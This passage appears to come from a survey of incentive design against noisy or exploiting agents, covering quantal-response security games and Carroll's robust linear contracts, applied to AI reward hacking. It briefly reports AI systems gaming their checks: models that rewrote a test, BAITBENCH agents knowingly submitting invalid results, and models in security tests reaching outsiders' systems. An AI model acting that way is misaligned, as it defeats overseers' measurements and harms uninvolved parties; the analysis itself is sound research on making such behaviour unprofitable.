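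The best penalty for this agent is about 13.5, which gives the designer a payoff of 3.6. The agent's payoff is then 8.65 for honest work, 9 for doing nothing and 1.85 for the shortcut. It works honestly 45% of the time, does nothing 54% of the time and takes the shortcut 1.5% of the time. A designer who expects a best response would never set the penalty above 10, because beyond that point the agent does better by doing nothing than by working honestly. That small difference in payoff barely affects the noisy agent's choices, and raising the penalty from 10 to 13.5 cuts its use of the shortcut from 6% to 1.5%.

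The best penalty falls as the agent becomes more rational. It is about 9.6 at λ = 1, 7.5 at λ = 2, 6.3 at λ = 5 and 5.9 at λ = 10, and it approaches 5 as λ grows without limit.

The designer needs no assumption about how a logit agent breaks ties, because a tiny change in the penalty changes the agent's choice probabilities only slightly, even when the agent is indifferent. The usual trick of raising the penalty to 5.01 therefore achieves almost nothing. At λ = 0.5, the resulting lead of 0.008 makes honest work only 0.4% more likely than the shortcut. Making honest work 100 times as likely takes a lead of 4.6/λ, which requires a penalty of 7.9 at λ = 2 and 16.5 at λ = 0.5.

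An action that a perfectly rational agent would never take can also affect the best design. Wu, Fang and colleagues give an example in which the agent gets 1 from its good action and 0.9 from its bad one, whatever the designer does. The designer's first option gives the designer 0.9 if the agent takes the good action and 100 if it takes the bad one, and the second gives 1.1 and −99. Against a perfectly rational agent, the second option is better by 0.2. A quantal-response agent with λ = 10 takes the bad action 27% of the time, so the first option is worth about 27.6 on average and the second about −25.8.

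An agent's mistakes also help a designer learn its payoffs. A best responder's choices show only which action it prefers, while the frequencies of a noisy agent's choices show how far apart the payoffs are. If an agent with λ = 0.5 picks one action three times as often as another, the payoffs differ by ln 3 / 0.5 ≈ 2.2. Wu, Fang and colleagues prove that a designer who knows λ and can see these frequencies exactly can learn the payoff differences by trying only as many strategies as the designer has moves, however many actions the agent has.

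The table compares penalties designed for different agents. The average payoffs in each λ column are for an agent that follows the logit rule with that λ.

| Penalty p | Designed for | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 | λ = 10 | Best responder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Friendly best responder | −3.8 | −4.4 | −5.2 | 9.5 or −20 |
| 5.56 | Largest margin | −2.5 | 0.7 | 9.0 | 9.4 |
| 7.5 | λ = 2 | 0.8 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 9.3 |
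| 13.5 | λ = 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.3 | 0 |

Of the four penalties, 13.5 works best against the noisiest agent, but it is the worst of the last three against a perfectly rational one. A perfectly rational agent gets 8.65 from working honestly and 9 from doing nothing, so it always does nothing, whereas this penalty relies on the agent sometimes working honestly by mistake.

### Experiments with human players

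*Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) describes an online game that researchers used to test these designs on people. Three guards protect eight gates, matching the number of terminals at Los Angeles airport. The player sees the chance that each gate is guarded, the reward for opening it unguarded and the penalty for being caught, then picks a gate. One gate had a guard 59% of the time, a reward of 8 and a penalty of −3, so it was worth about 1.5 points on average.

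Before quantal response, the best-performing design against people was COBRA, which James Pita and others published in 2010. COBRA allows for people's tendency to perceive unequal probabilities as closer to equal than they are, and for the possibility that they may settle for any target whose value is within ε of the best. It chooses the schedule with the best worst case over those targets, so its protection ends abruptly at ε, just as the δ-robust solution's protection ends at δ.

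Yang and colleagues replaced the cutoff with the logit rule. They first estimated λ at 0.76 from the COBRA experiments' data, meaning that players picked a gate worth one point more about 2.1 times as often. They then had 80 people play 35 games each, covering seven payoff tables and five guard schedules, to set the parameters of the competing models. In later tests, the quantal-response schedules earned the defender significantly more than COBRA did. A variant that allowed for people's attraction to the least-guarded gate did even better in some situations.

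Yang and colleagues also found that the three COBRA payoff tables they reused were unusually alike. When they sorted 1,000 random tables into four groups, all three COBRA tables fell into the same group. A comparison of two designs can depend heavily on which tables the researchers choose, and the next study, which reversed the ranking, used many more tables.

### MATCH and its guarantee

In 2012 Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, argued that defenders rarely have enough data to estimate λ. If the model wrongly predicts that few people will attack a target, the defender leaves it nearly unguarded. Their method, MATCH, assumes nothing about how likely each mistake is. It compares the target that is best for the attacker with every other target, and requires that

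defender's loss from the switch ≤ β × attacker's loss from the switch.

With β = 1, if an attacker gives up 2 points by choosing a worse target, the defender loses at most 2 points. This limit grows in proportion to what the attacker gives up, and it is zero when the attacker switches between tied targets. At β = 0 the method gives the best guarantee against an attacker who might do anything, and at very large β it gives the ordinary Stackelberg solution.

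The right β depends on how much each side has at stake. In the worked example, at any penalty between 5 and 10, an agent that does nothing instead of working honestly loses at most 0.5, while the designer loses at least 9. With β = 1, the designer can meet the guarantee only by giving up on honest work. The designer can protect its full payoff from honest work only if β is at least about 26. At β = 30, the method gives a penalty of about 6.2, and honest work is then worth 9.38 to the designer.

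Pita and colleagues compared MATCH, with β fixed at 1, against quantal response on 104 payoff tables, using 8,823 games played by 363 people. On the four tables taken from earlier work, MATCH did significantly better in two and showed no clear difference in the other two. It also won far more often on the 100 new tables. The logit rule with λ = 0.75 fitted the players' choices badly, and a statistical test rejected it in 83 of the 100 new tables.

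They then refitted λ separately for 15 tables where MATCH had won. The estimates ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, which suggests that λ depends on both the player and the game, and that a single estimate cannot serve for all games. With the new values and 41 players, MATCH was still better in eight tables, and the test rejected the logit rule in all 15. This part of the comparison favoured MATCH because it included only tables where MATCH had already won.

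### A better account of what players want

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, suspected that the fault lay in the payoffs and not in the randomness. Players may not multiply rewards by probabilities at all. The researchers kept the logit rule but replaced the expected value of a target with a weighted sum of what the player sees:

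w₁ × chance of a guard + w₂ × reward + w₃ × penalty.

The weights estimated from 33 people playing 10 games were −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15. Raising the chance of a guard by ten percentage points therefore cuts the odds of an attack on that target by almost two thirds, while one more point of reward raises them by about 45%. The new model was consistent with players' choices on 51 of 100 tables from the MATCH study, compared with 8 for the standard logit rule.

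Nguyen and colleagues tested the resulting schedules in further experiments with 547 people and 11,102 games. The table shows how often one design was better by a statistically significant amount. Its first two rows are Pita and colleagues' results.

| Designs compared | Players | Payoff tables | First better | No clear difference | Second better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit rule vs MATCH | Online workers | 100 | 6 | 52 | 42 |
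| Refitted logit rule vs MATCH | Online workers | 15 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| Weighted-sum model vs MATCH | Online workers | 22 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Weighted-sum model vs improved MATCH | Online workers | 22 | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Weighted-sum model vs MATCH | Intelligence experts | 22 | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Weighted-sum model vs MATCH, 24 gates | Online workers | 22 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Refitted weighted-sum model vs MATCH, 24 gates | Online workers | 22 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

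The improved MATCH, which used the same weighted sum and a tuned β, nearly closed the gap. Most of the advantage therefore came from a better description of what players respond to, which also helps a robust design.

The experts were 27 people who had served in an elite Israeli intelligence unit. A schedule designed for a perfectly rational attacker did worse against them than the weighted-sum design in all 22 tables, and significantly worse in 19. Nguyen and colleagues then measured rationality with the standard logit rule and found a λ of 0.91 for the experts and 0.77 for the online workers. Even the experts were therefore far from best response, although they were choosing for small stakes from a short list on a screen.

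A good fit is weaker evidence for quantal response than it may seem. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that the general theory can reproduce any pattern of behaviour in any game of the standard type, even under strong restrictions on the errors. A meaningful test requires further assumptions, such as the logit form with a single λ. That version failed in most of the tables in the MATCH study.

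### Use in the field

*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) identifies PROTECT, a system that randomizes US Coast Guard patrol schedules in Boston harbour, as the first field use of quantal response in security games. Attacks on harbours are rare, so PROTECT's designers, like the airport planners, have difficulty checking a model of the attacker.

Poaching and illegal fishing provide more data, because offenders strike often and plan little. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018) describes how researchers fitted the weighted-sum model to experiments on such repeated attacks. The fitted weight on patrols was positive, as if patrols attracted poachers, but the players had actually avoided heavily patrolled areas and gone to areas with moderate or light patrols. The researchers corrected this by adding a curve to the model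 for how people misperceive probabilities. They also found that players tended to return to similar targets after succeeding and avoid them after failing, which a fixed λ cannot represent.

Laboratory players also know more than real attackers. Pita, Yang and colleagues, in *Toward Addressing Human Behavior with Observational Uncertainty in Security Games*, point out that standard models assume the attacker observes the defender's strategy perfectly. Researchers also disagree about which model of human error is best. Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021), in *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*, therefore trained a neural network to predict the defender's payoff directly from past attacks. It did better than designs that assumed perfect attackers. However, the past attacks were simulated and came from the same decision rule as the test attacks, so the experiment does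 not show how the method performs when the attacker changes.

### Value promised and value realized at ties

Rahman and colleagues ask how quantal response can help a designer who does not believe that the attacker follows it. In their game, a defender spreads decoys at random over a computer network, and an attacker who knows the probabilities picks one machine. The defender gains if the attacker hits a decoy and loses if the attacker hits a real machine. Networks contain many identical machines, so an ordinary Stackelberg design leaves the attacker indifferent between several targets.

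Their theorem compares the ordinary design's predicted payoff with the payoff it delivers. The prediction counts only the tied target that is best for the defender. Against a logit attacker, the defender's payoff under the same design approaches the average over all the tied targets as λ grows without limit. The proof shows that the probability of every target outside the tie shrinks to zero. The tied targets give the attacker equal payoffs, so the logit rule gives them equal probabilities at every λ.

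In the worked example, the designer expects 9.5 from a penalty of 5 but gets −5.25, the average over honest work and shortcut A, even when the agent is almost perfectly rational.

In the main version of the network game, with 16 machines, five targets tied. The defender's predicted payoff under the ordinary design was −76.9, and the defender received about −77.4. When the researchers valued the machines with another standard formula, nine targets tied, with payoffs to the defender between −63.1 and −91.7. The predicted payoff was −63.1, and the defender received about −80. The loss from a tie therefore depends on how much the defender's payoff varies across the tied targets.

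### When the model of the attacker is wrong

Rahman and colleagues computed quantal designs for six assumed values of λ between 0.5 and 50, then tested each against attackers with each of the six values. They repeated this for two network sizes and two ways of scoring the machines, which gave 144 combinations. The quantal design did better than the ordinary Stackelberg design in all 144, including those where the assumed λ was wrong by a factor of 100.

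The margins in the main version were small, between 0.03 and 0.49 on payoffs of about −77, because the two designs placed decoys on nearly the same machines in nearly the same proportions. The gains of 46% to 175% in the abstract come from a separate set of 25 configurations with rebuilt payoffs, and are hard to reconcile with gains below 1% in the main version of the game. The consistency of the wins is better evidence than their size, as Rahman and colleagues also say. They did not compare against MATCH or a δ-robust design, so the wins show only that quantal response is safer than ignoring ties.

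In a harder test, the researchers took one design tuned to λ = 2 and ran it against 18 attackers, some of whom did not follow the logit rule. Some attackers' errors followed a different distribution, and others accepted any target within 0.5 of the best and chose among those either at random or in the way that was worst for the defender. The quantal design beat the ordinary one against 12 attackers, by up to 1.08 points, and performed practically the same against two.

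Against the other four attackers, the design that protects against mistakes scored 0.12 to 0.24 points below the ordinary design. Three of these attackers chose a single best target except for random slips, which they made 10%, 25% or 50% of the time. The fourth chose the target that would be best if the defender spread decoys evenly. All four concentrated on one of the tied targets, which happened to be the one that favored the ordinary design. Protecting against mistakes slightly lowers the defender's score when the attacker reliably makes the choice the defender hoped for.

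In the network game, the attacker that did the most damage made errors at a moderate rate. With eight machines, the defender's best result was −47.3 against an attacker with λ = 0.1, −51.2 at λ = 0.5, −49.9 at λ = 2 and close to −48.9 at very high λ. A nearly random attacker often wastes its attack on an unimportant machine, and a nearly perfect one is predictable enough to steer. An attacker in between is good enough to find valuable targets but too erratic to steer reliably.

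This pattern depends on the game. In the worked example, the designer's best payoff rises with λ, from −3.3 at λ = 0 to 3.6 at 0.5, 5.5 at 2 and 9.2 at 10. A random agent there takes the shortcut a third of the time, whereas a random attacker on a network does relatively little harm.

### Unlisted and duplicated actions

The logit rule gives every listed action some probability but gives unlisted actions none at any λ, so a quantal design can be less cautious than it looks. If the agent in the worked example also has shortcut B, which the detector seldom flags, then at p = 13.5 the agent's payoff from B is 11.3, more than from any listed action. An agent with λ = 0.5 takes B 63% of the time, and the designer's average payoff is −11.2 instead of the predicted 3.6. Designing for a lower λ does not help, because it only spreads probability more evenly over the listed actions.

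The second limit is that the logit rule's predictions depend on how the designer divides behaviour into actions. Suppose the designer lists doing nothing as two entries with the same payoffs, "decline the task" and "submit an empty answer". The rule gives each entry its own share of the probability. At p = 13.5 and λ = 0.5, the predicted probability of honest work falls from 45% to 29%, although nothing about the agent has changed. If the designer lists shortcut A twice instead, the computed best penalty rises from 13.5 to about 15.2.

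This happens because the rule fixes the odds between any two actions without regard to the others, a property known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. A real attacker may treat three identical servers as one option and, after choosing it, pick one of them at random. Rahman and colleagues recommend a nested version of the rule, in which the agent first chooses a group of similar actions and then an action within the group. The nested version takes more computation, and the designer has to decide which actions belong together. For an agent that writes its own programs, neither the number of actions nor the grouping is obvious.

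### Whether a fitted λ carries over

λ has no meaning without the units of the payoffs. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that multiplying all payoffs by some number divides the fitted λ by the same number. Wu, Fang and colleagues report that experiments with people give values between 4 and 16 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) studies users who value a service at about half a cent, and the same human range becomes 800 to 3,200 in dollars. If the rewards in the worked example were divided by 14, so that the largest became 1, a λ of 0.5 would become 7, which is well within the human range.

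A language model's λ depends partly on its temperature, which controls how randomly it samples words, so the operator can make the model look more or less rational by changing that setting. *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026) asked a model to infer from the colour of a ball which of two boxes it came from. The answers fitted the logit rule well, and the fitted λ was practically infinite at temperature 0, 13.25 at 0.5 and 8.93 at 1. Setting the temperature to zero removes only the randomness. A model that misunderstands the problem will then make the same mistake every time, as will every copy of it, whereas the designer's average assumes that mistakes are occasional and independent.

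*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* also estimates λ for language models, but does not compare its estimates with human ones because its λ does not measure rationality in the game itself. Other evidence suggests that λ values estimated from people would transfer badly to language models. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 studies that compare the two in strategic settings. In a game where players try to guess a fraction of the average guess, models played closer to the Nash equilibrium than people did. In a simulated market, models varied less from one another than people do.

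One language model also can't be used as a proxy for another. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) had six models play a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, raising one player's prize for a particular move should change only the opponent's choices. All six models changed their own choices when their prize was raised, with estimated effects of 0.33 to 0.36 instead of zero. Quantal response predicts a shift of this kind. But the models differed widely when they played the opponent. In one setting, Claude Haiku chose the move called "left" in 19.4% of replies, Qwen3.8 in 2.3% and Gemini never.

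*Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) summarizes earlier studies as showing that language models' strategic choices vary with the game, the model, the framing of the prompt and what they know about their opponents. A λ fitted to one model in one setting is therefore a poor guide to how another model will behave, or even how the same model will behave with a different prompt.

If later systems make fewer random mistakes, a λ fitted to current systems will be too low for them. A penalty based on that λ can then fail, as the penalty of 13.5 does against better agents in the worked example. A designer can also plan for a range of λ values. Rahman and colleagues tried this in the network game, with one design for the average over the range and another for the worst case. Both performed almost the same as the design tuned to λ = 2.

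In the worked example, planning for a range of λ makes a larger difference. A penalty of 9.9 gives the designer a payoff of 2.9 at λ = 0.5 and more at every higher λ, up to 9.01 against a best responder. That is about 0.7 less than the penalty of 13.5 gives against the noisiest agent, but it keeps honest work the best choice for a best responder. The lower penalty protects the designer however much better the agent gets at choosing from the listed actions, but not against actions missing from the list.

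## Payments tied to outcomes when the agent's actions are unknown

A penalty on particular behaviour works only if the designer has thought of that behaviour or can detect it. A designer who can measure the result of the work can pay for the result instead, however the agent achieved it. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) works out the best way to do this when the agent may have any number of actions that the designer does not know about.

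### The model and its guarantee

In Carroll's model, the agent picks an action that the designer cannot see. Each action has a nonnegative cost to the agent and produces an output that may depend partly on chance. The designer sees only the output y, which is also nonnegative, and pays the agent an amount that depends on it. The payment cannot be negative, so the designer can reward the agent but not fine it. The designer keeps the output minus the payment, and the agent gets the payment minus its cost.

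The designer knows some of the agent's actions, including at least one that produces more on average than it costs. The agent may also have any other actions, and the designer has no idea how likely each possible set of actions is. The designer therefore judges a payment rule by the lowest average payoff it could receive across all these sets. The robust designs described earlier also plan for the worst case, but only among listed actions.

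Carroll proves that no payment rule guarantees the designer more than the best linear rule, which pays the agent a fixed share of output.

It is easy to see why a fixed share guarantees anything. Let V be the agent's best payoff from the known actions when its share is α. The known actions are still available in any larger set, so whatever the agent chooses gives it a payoff of at least V. Its cost is not negative, so its average payment must also be at least V. For every unit that the designer pays out, it keeps (1 − α)/α units, so

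designer's average payoff ≥ (1 − α)/α × V.

Having actions the designer didn't list can't make the agent worse off, but this alone doesn't put a lower limit on the designer's payoff. If the designer pays the agent a fixed share of the outcome, the designer's payoff rises and falls with the agent's payment, so a lower limit on the payment also gives a lower limit on the designer's payoff.

### A known action with output 100 and cost 25

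Suppose the designer knows of one action, which produces 100 and costs the agent 25. A quarter of the output just covers the cost, so a designer who believes this is the agent's only productive action will offer a quarter and expect to keep 75.

At a quarter share, the known action gives the agent 25 − 25 = 0. If the agent also has a costless action that produces an output of 1, it earns 0.25 by taking that action instead, and the designer gets 0.75 rather than 75. An action with a smaller output would leave the designer with even less, so a quarter share guarantees the designer nothing.

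A half share gives the agent 50 − 25 = 25 from the known action. The agent will switch to another action only if that action pays it at least 25, which requires an output of at least 50. The designer keeps the other half, so it gets at least 25.

| Agent's share | Designer's payoff from the known action | Lowest output the agent could prefer | Designer's guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75 | 0 | 0 |
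| 26% | 74 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| 40% | 60 | 37.5 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 60% | 40 | 58.3 | 23.3 |
| 75% | 25 | 66.7 | 16.7 |

Raising the share from 25% to 26% makes the agent strictly prefer the known action to doing nothing, but the guarantee is still only 2.8. The guarantee changes slowly near the best share, so missing that share by ten percentage points lowers the guarantee by at most 2.5.

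For a known action with average output E and cost c, the best share is √(c/E), which guarantees the designer (√E − √c)². With E = 100 and c = 25, the share is 0.5 and the guarantee is 25. A designer who knows several actions bases the share on the one with the largest √E − √c, which may not be the one with the largest surplus. For example, an action that produces 60 at a cost of 4 has a surplus of 56, compared with 75 for the first action, but its guarantee is higher, at about 33, because the agent needs less pay to cover its cost.

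### Why other payment rules guarantee less

A bonus for reaching a target lets the agent earn its pay with less output. Suppose the designer pays 50 whenever output reaches 80, and nothing otherwise. The known action still gives the agent 25. But a costless action that produces 80 slightly more than half the time, and nothing otherwise, gives the agent slightly more than 25. If the agent takes this action, average output is about 40 and the designer keeps about 15.

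Carroll's proof shows how to improve such a rule. The designer plots every possible output against its payment and draws the straight line that touches the plot from above at the designer's worst case. In the example, the line runs from a payment of 0 at output 0 to a payment of 50 at output 80, so the agent receives 62.5% of output. The line never pays less than the bonus rule, so the agent's payoff from the known action is at least as high as it was. Because the line also ties the designer's payoff to the agent's payment, the guarantee cannot fall, and here it rises from 15 to 22.5. If the line pays something at zero output, the designer can remove that fixed amount without changing the agent's choice.

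The proof requires the agent's possible actions to be varied enough, but there don't need to be many of them. The theorem still holds if the designer expects at most one unlisted action, as long as that action could be anything. It can fail if the designer knows that every unlisted action resembles a listed one.

The worst case in the model is an agent that produces a lot for free, which is often unrealistic. Carroll shows that a linear rule remains best when the designer knows a minimum cost for each level of average output. If that minimum also depends on other things the designer can observe, the best rule adds a term for each of them. A detector's reading could in principle be one of these, which would bring a kind of penalty back into the payment. But the designer would need to know how much it costs the agent to keep the reading low by any means, including means nobody has listed.

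A designer can improve on the best fixed share by drawing the share at random. Peng and Tang (2024) derive the best way to do this in *Optimal Robust Contract Design*. In the example, the share ranges from 0 to about 0.62, and the designer's guaranteed average payoff rises from 25 to about 38. Randomizing helps because an unlisted action that hurts the designer badly at one share does less harm at another.

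Randomizing the share helps only if the agent's set of actions is fixed before the draw, so that it cannot depend on the share. An AI system that searches for new methods after learning its share could therefore undo the advantage.

### Unknown probabilities and repeated contracts

Linear payment also protects a designer who knows each action's cost and average output but not the exact odds of each outcome, as *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) shows. Under a linear rule, the average payment depends only on average output, so neither the agent's choice nor the designer's average payoff depends on the missing odds. For any other rule, some probabilities consistent with the known averages leave the designer no better off than a linear rule would. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) extends the result to agents that divide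 their effort among several tasks, with a separate rate of pay for each.

A designer who knows all the agent's possible actions may earn less with a linear rule than with the best rule. In one of the 2018 paper's examples, the agent can produce 1 for free or 3 at a cost of 4/3. A payment of 4/3 for the higher output leaves the designer with 5/3, while no linear rule leaves it with more than 1. With n actions, the best rule can earn up to n times as much as the best linear one. The gap is large only when there are many actions whose costs and average outputs both vary widely. An AI agent that can do almost anything on a computer may have such a range of actions, but the designer is unlikely to know them all.

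Linear rules are also easier to tune by trial. According to the survey by Dütting and colleagues, a designer who sets the share slightly too high loses only slightly. For payment rules in general, the assurance is weaker. Any rule can be changed in some direction without a large loss, but no further structure speeds up the search for the best one. With a linear rule, a thousand times as many rounds of trial multiply the designer's total loss by about 100. With general rules and eight possible outcomes, the factor is at least about 500 in the worst case.

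Carroll's designer sets the share once, but most designers can watch what the agent does and adjust. *Robust Contracts with Exploration* (Liu, 2022) studies a designer who hires a series of agents and sees which action each one chooses. If actions can appear over time but never disappear, a linear rule is best in every round, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. Each newly seen action joins the known set, so the guarantee can rise but not fall. In the example, seeing an agent produce 60 at a cost of 4 would raise the guarantee for the next round from 25 to 33. When a designer patches a penalty, by contrast, each newly found exploit shows that the previous design was failing.

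The prospect of learning also changes the first offer. With two rounds and one known action, the designer should at first pay more than Carroll's share, because a higher share makes the agent more likely to reveal a valuable action. If the set of actions never changes, the designer should pay less than Carroll's share. In that case, the agent's choice also rules out every action it would have preferred, and the designer can use this by offering the same terms again.

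Liu assumes that the designer learns the action's cost and the probabilities of its outcomes, not just a single result, and acknowledges that this is a strong assumption. For an AI agent, a designer might approximate this by logging many attempts at the same task, but the logs would have to record what the agent really did.

### Several identical agents

A linear rule may not be best when there are several agents. Kambhampati (2024), in *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents*, studies agents that can take the same actions, work on separate tasks and cannot affect each other's results. Every optimal rule in this setting is nonlinear and makes each agent's pay depend on the others' results.

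One of the paper's examples, scaled to the numbers above, has two agents that each produce either 100 or nothing. The known action always succeeds and costs 25. The designer fears one unlisted action, which costs nothing and succeeds slightly more than half the time. If each agent gets 50 for its own success, both switch to the unlisted action and the designer gets about 25 per agent. If each agent instead gets 50 only when both succeed, they still switch, but both succeed only about a quarter of the time, so the average payment is about 12.5 per agent and the designer keeps about 37.5. In this worst case, the agents work no harder under the joint bonus, but the designer pays them less.

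If agents can influence one another, linear pay can be best again. Kambhampati describes a result by Dai and Toikka for teams in which the designer considers every form of interaction possible. Pay that makes the agents compete can then leave the designer with nothing, because one agent may be able to damage another's work. The best pay rule gives each agent a share of the team's total output.

Copies of one AI model can take the same actions, as Kambhampati assumes, but they also tend to make the same mistakes. If they always succeeded or failed together, both would succeed half the time in the example, and the joint bonus would be no better than separate pay.

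### Harms below zero and gains from other sources

In Carroll's model, the worst possible output is zero. If an agent can cause losses, paying it a share of output could make the payment negative. Carroll avoids this by paying a share of the amount by which output exceeds the worst possible output, but then an agent that does nothing also gets paid.

In the worked example, possible losses nearly eliminate the guarantee. Suppose the designer drops the proxy reward and the penalty and pays the agent a share of the work's true value. Honest work is worth 10 to the designer and costs the agent 1, while doing nothing has no value and no cost. If no action could cause a loss, a share of about 32% would guarantee the designer 4.7. But shortcuts can cause a loss of 20, so the designer has to add 20 to the value and pay a share of the total. The best share is then about 18%, and the guarantee is only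 0.05. If an unlisted shortcut could cause a loss of 100, no payment would guarantee more than 0.

These limits would not apply if the designer could charge the agent. In the example with output 100, the designer could sell the agent the right to all its output for 75. The agent could still break even with the known action, so the designer would be sure of 75. An employee usually cannot pay that much in advance, and Carroll rules out such a sale by requiring that payments to the agent never be negative.

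The guarantee also shrinks if the agent can gain from something besides its pay, such as taking part of the output for itself. Adding the largest possible outside gain to the cost in Carroll's formula gives the new guarantee. If the agent could gain up to 24 from an unlisted action, the guarantee in the example would fall from 25 to (√100 − √49)² = 9, with a share of 70%. If it could gain 75 or more, there would be no guarantee. Carroll therefore considers the model unsuitable for an agent that might steal all the output.

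### Outcome payments for AI systems

Carroll's model fits most directly when one business pays another for an AI agent's work. The survey by Dütting and colleagues gives the example of an AI agent creating a brand's marketing campaign. Providers usually charge by subscription or by the token, the unit of text that a language model processes, but payment based on profit or audience engagement would better align the provider's incentives with the brand's. The provider bears the cost of running the model and may have cheaper ways of doing the job that the customer does not know about. A share of profit is closer to what the theorem requires than payment for engagement, because an agent can raise engagement without selling anything.

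In training, a reward is only a number, so the designer gives up nothing by granting it and can make it negative. If the reward equals the agent's true output, the agent will switch from the known action only to one that produces at least 75, and the designer keeps all of that output. If the reward is ten times the output and the cost of effort stays the same, that minimum rises to 97.5. If the agent causes harm that makes its output negative, it loses reward. The designer therefore does not have to trade off its own share against the agent's, but it does have to measure the true output.

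The theorem assumes this measurement is available, but a designer who uses a proxy reward usually lacks it. Suppose the agent receives half of the measured output and finds a costless action that produces nothing but raises the measured output to 100. The agent earns 50, compared with 25 for honest work, and the designer loses 50. Changing the share does not help, because the false 100 always pays as much as the real one and saves the agent the cost of 25. The proof fails at its last step, where the designer keeps (1 − α)/α for each unit it pays out, because that is true only if the payment is a share of real output.

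In the puzzle environment from the first section, the models that rewrote the test did this. Paying them a share of the test result would have rewarded them as much as the original proxy did.

Small measurement errors do much less damage. If the measured output is never more than 10 above the true output, the designer's guarantee falls from 25 to no less than 15. A designer who could limit the error for every action the agent might take could therefore use an imperfect measure. But those actions include ways of tampering with the measurement that nobody has listed, so the designer again faces the problem that made penalties unreliable.

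Even a perfect measure of the designer's payoff may leave out harm to others. An agent with a share of a company's profits has no reason to avoid damage the company never pays for. In the security tests Anthropic reported, the models reached systems whose owners had no part in the tests. Carroll's theorem would not have protected those owners, because it guarantees only the designer's payoff.

The theorem also assumes that the agent does at least as well as it could with the known actions. If an agent on a half share falls short of that by 5, the guarantee drops from 25 to 20. Bacchiocchi and colleagues design payments for agents that fall short, partly with AI agents in mind, but they consider only the worst response among known actions. An agent in training may fall short by much more, as when a reset button stopped Metoyer's agents from learning a task they had previously solved.

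Carroll also assumes that the designer and the agent agree about what each action is likely to produce. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) drops this assumption. The agent acts on its own model of the environment, which may be wrong and which the designer does not know. If the designer ignores this, the agent may behave differently than expected or refuse the contract. Under the proposed remedy, the designer starts with a set of models the agent might hold and updates their probabilities from the agent's responses, so the result depends on which models the designer includes.

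In the example, suppose an agent on a half share believes that the known action will produce 60 instead of 100. It expects to net only 5 from that action, so it would prefer a costless action that produces slightly more than 10. The designer would then get about 5.

### How much caution is worth

A guarantee is expensive if unlisted actions are unlikely. In the example, a half share costs the designer 25 whenever the agent takes the known action. Suppose the agent has the worst unlisted action the model allows with probability q, and otherwise has only the known one. The designer's average payoff is highest at a share of √q/2 or about a quarter, whichever is larger, so the designer should pay more than a quarter only if q is above 25%. If q is 50%, the best share is about 35%.

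*Friend or Foe* (2025) uses similar reasoning for a designer who decides what information to give an AI without knowing whether the AI is aligned with them. An aligned AI uses the information to help and a misaligned one uses it to do harm, so each choice has a best-case and a worst-case payoff. A designer who can estimate the probability that the AI is misaligned can weight the two payoffs by that probability. One who cannot may prefer to maximize the worst-case payoff, as Carroll's designer does.

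### Incomplete contracts

Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not specify what should happen in every situation. According to *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield applied this idea to AI in 2019, treating the reward a developer gives an AI system as a contract and reward hacking as a consequence of the contract's gaps.

A courier may be paid for each parcel delivered under a contract that doesn't cover what to do if a parcel won't fit through the door. The courier still knows not to break the door, because law and custom supply unwritten terms. An AI system that responds only to its reward has no such terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore proposed research on AI that can work out unwritten terms from laws and norms, as people do.

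Carroll's designer makes the contract simple enough that its gaps do little harm, while Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want an agent that fills the gaps well. Their approach could work where the designer cannot measure the outcome, but the agent must follow the unwritten terms as well as understand them. The agents in BAITBENCH that knowingly submitted invalid results seem to have understood the unwritten term and broken it anyway.

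The 2019 proposal is mostly conceptual. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* also treats the reward as a contract, but poses the choice of reward as an optimization problem. The developer chooses the reward, and the language model responds with some randomness, much like an agent that follows the logit rule. This gives developers a reward they can compute, but that reward again depends on a particular model of how the agent responds.
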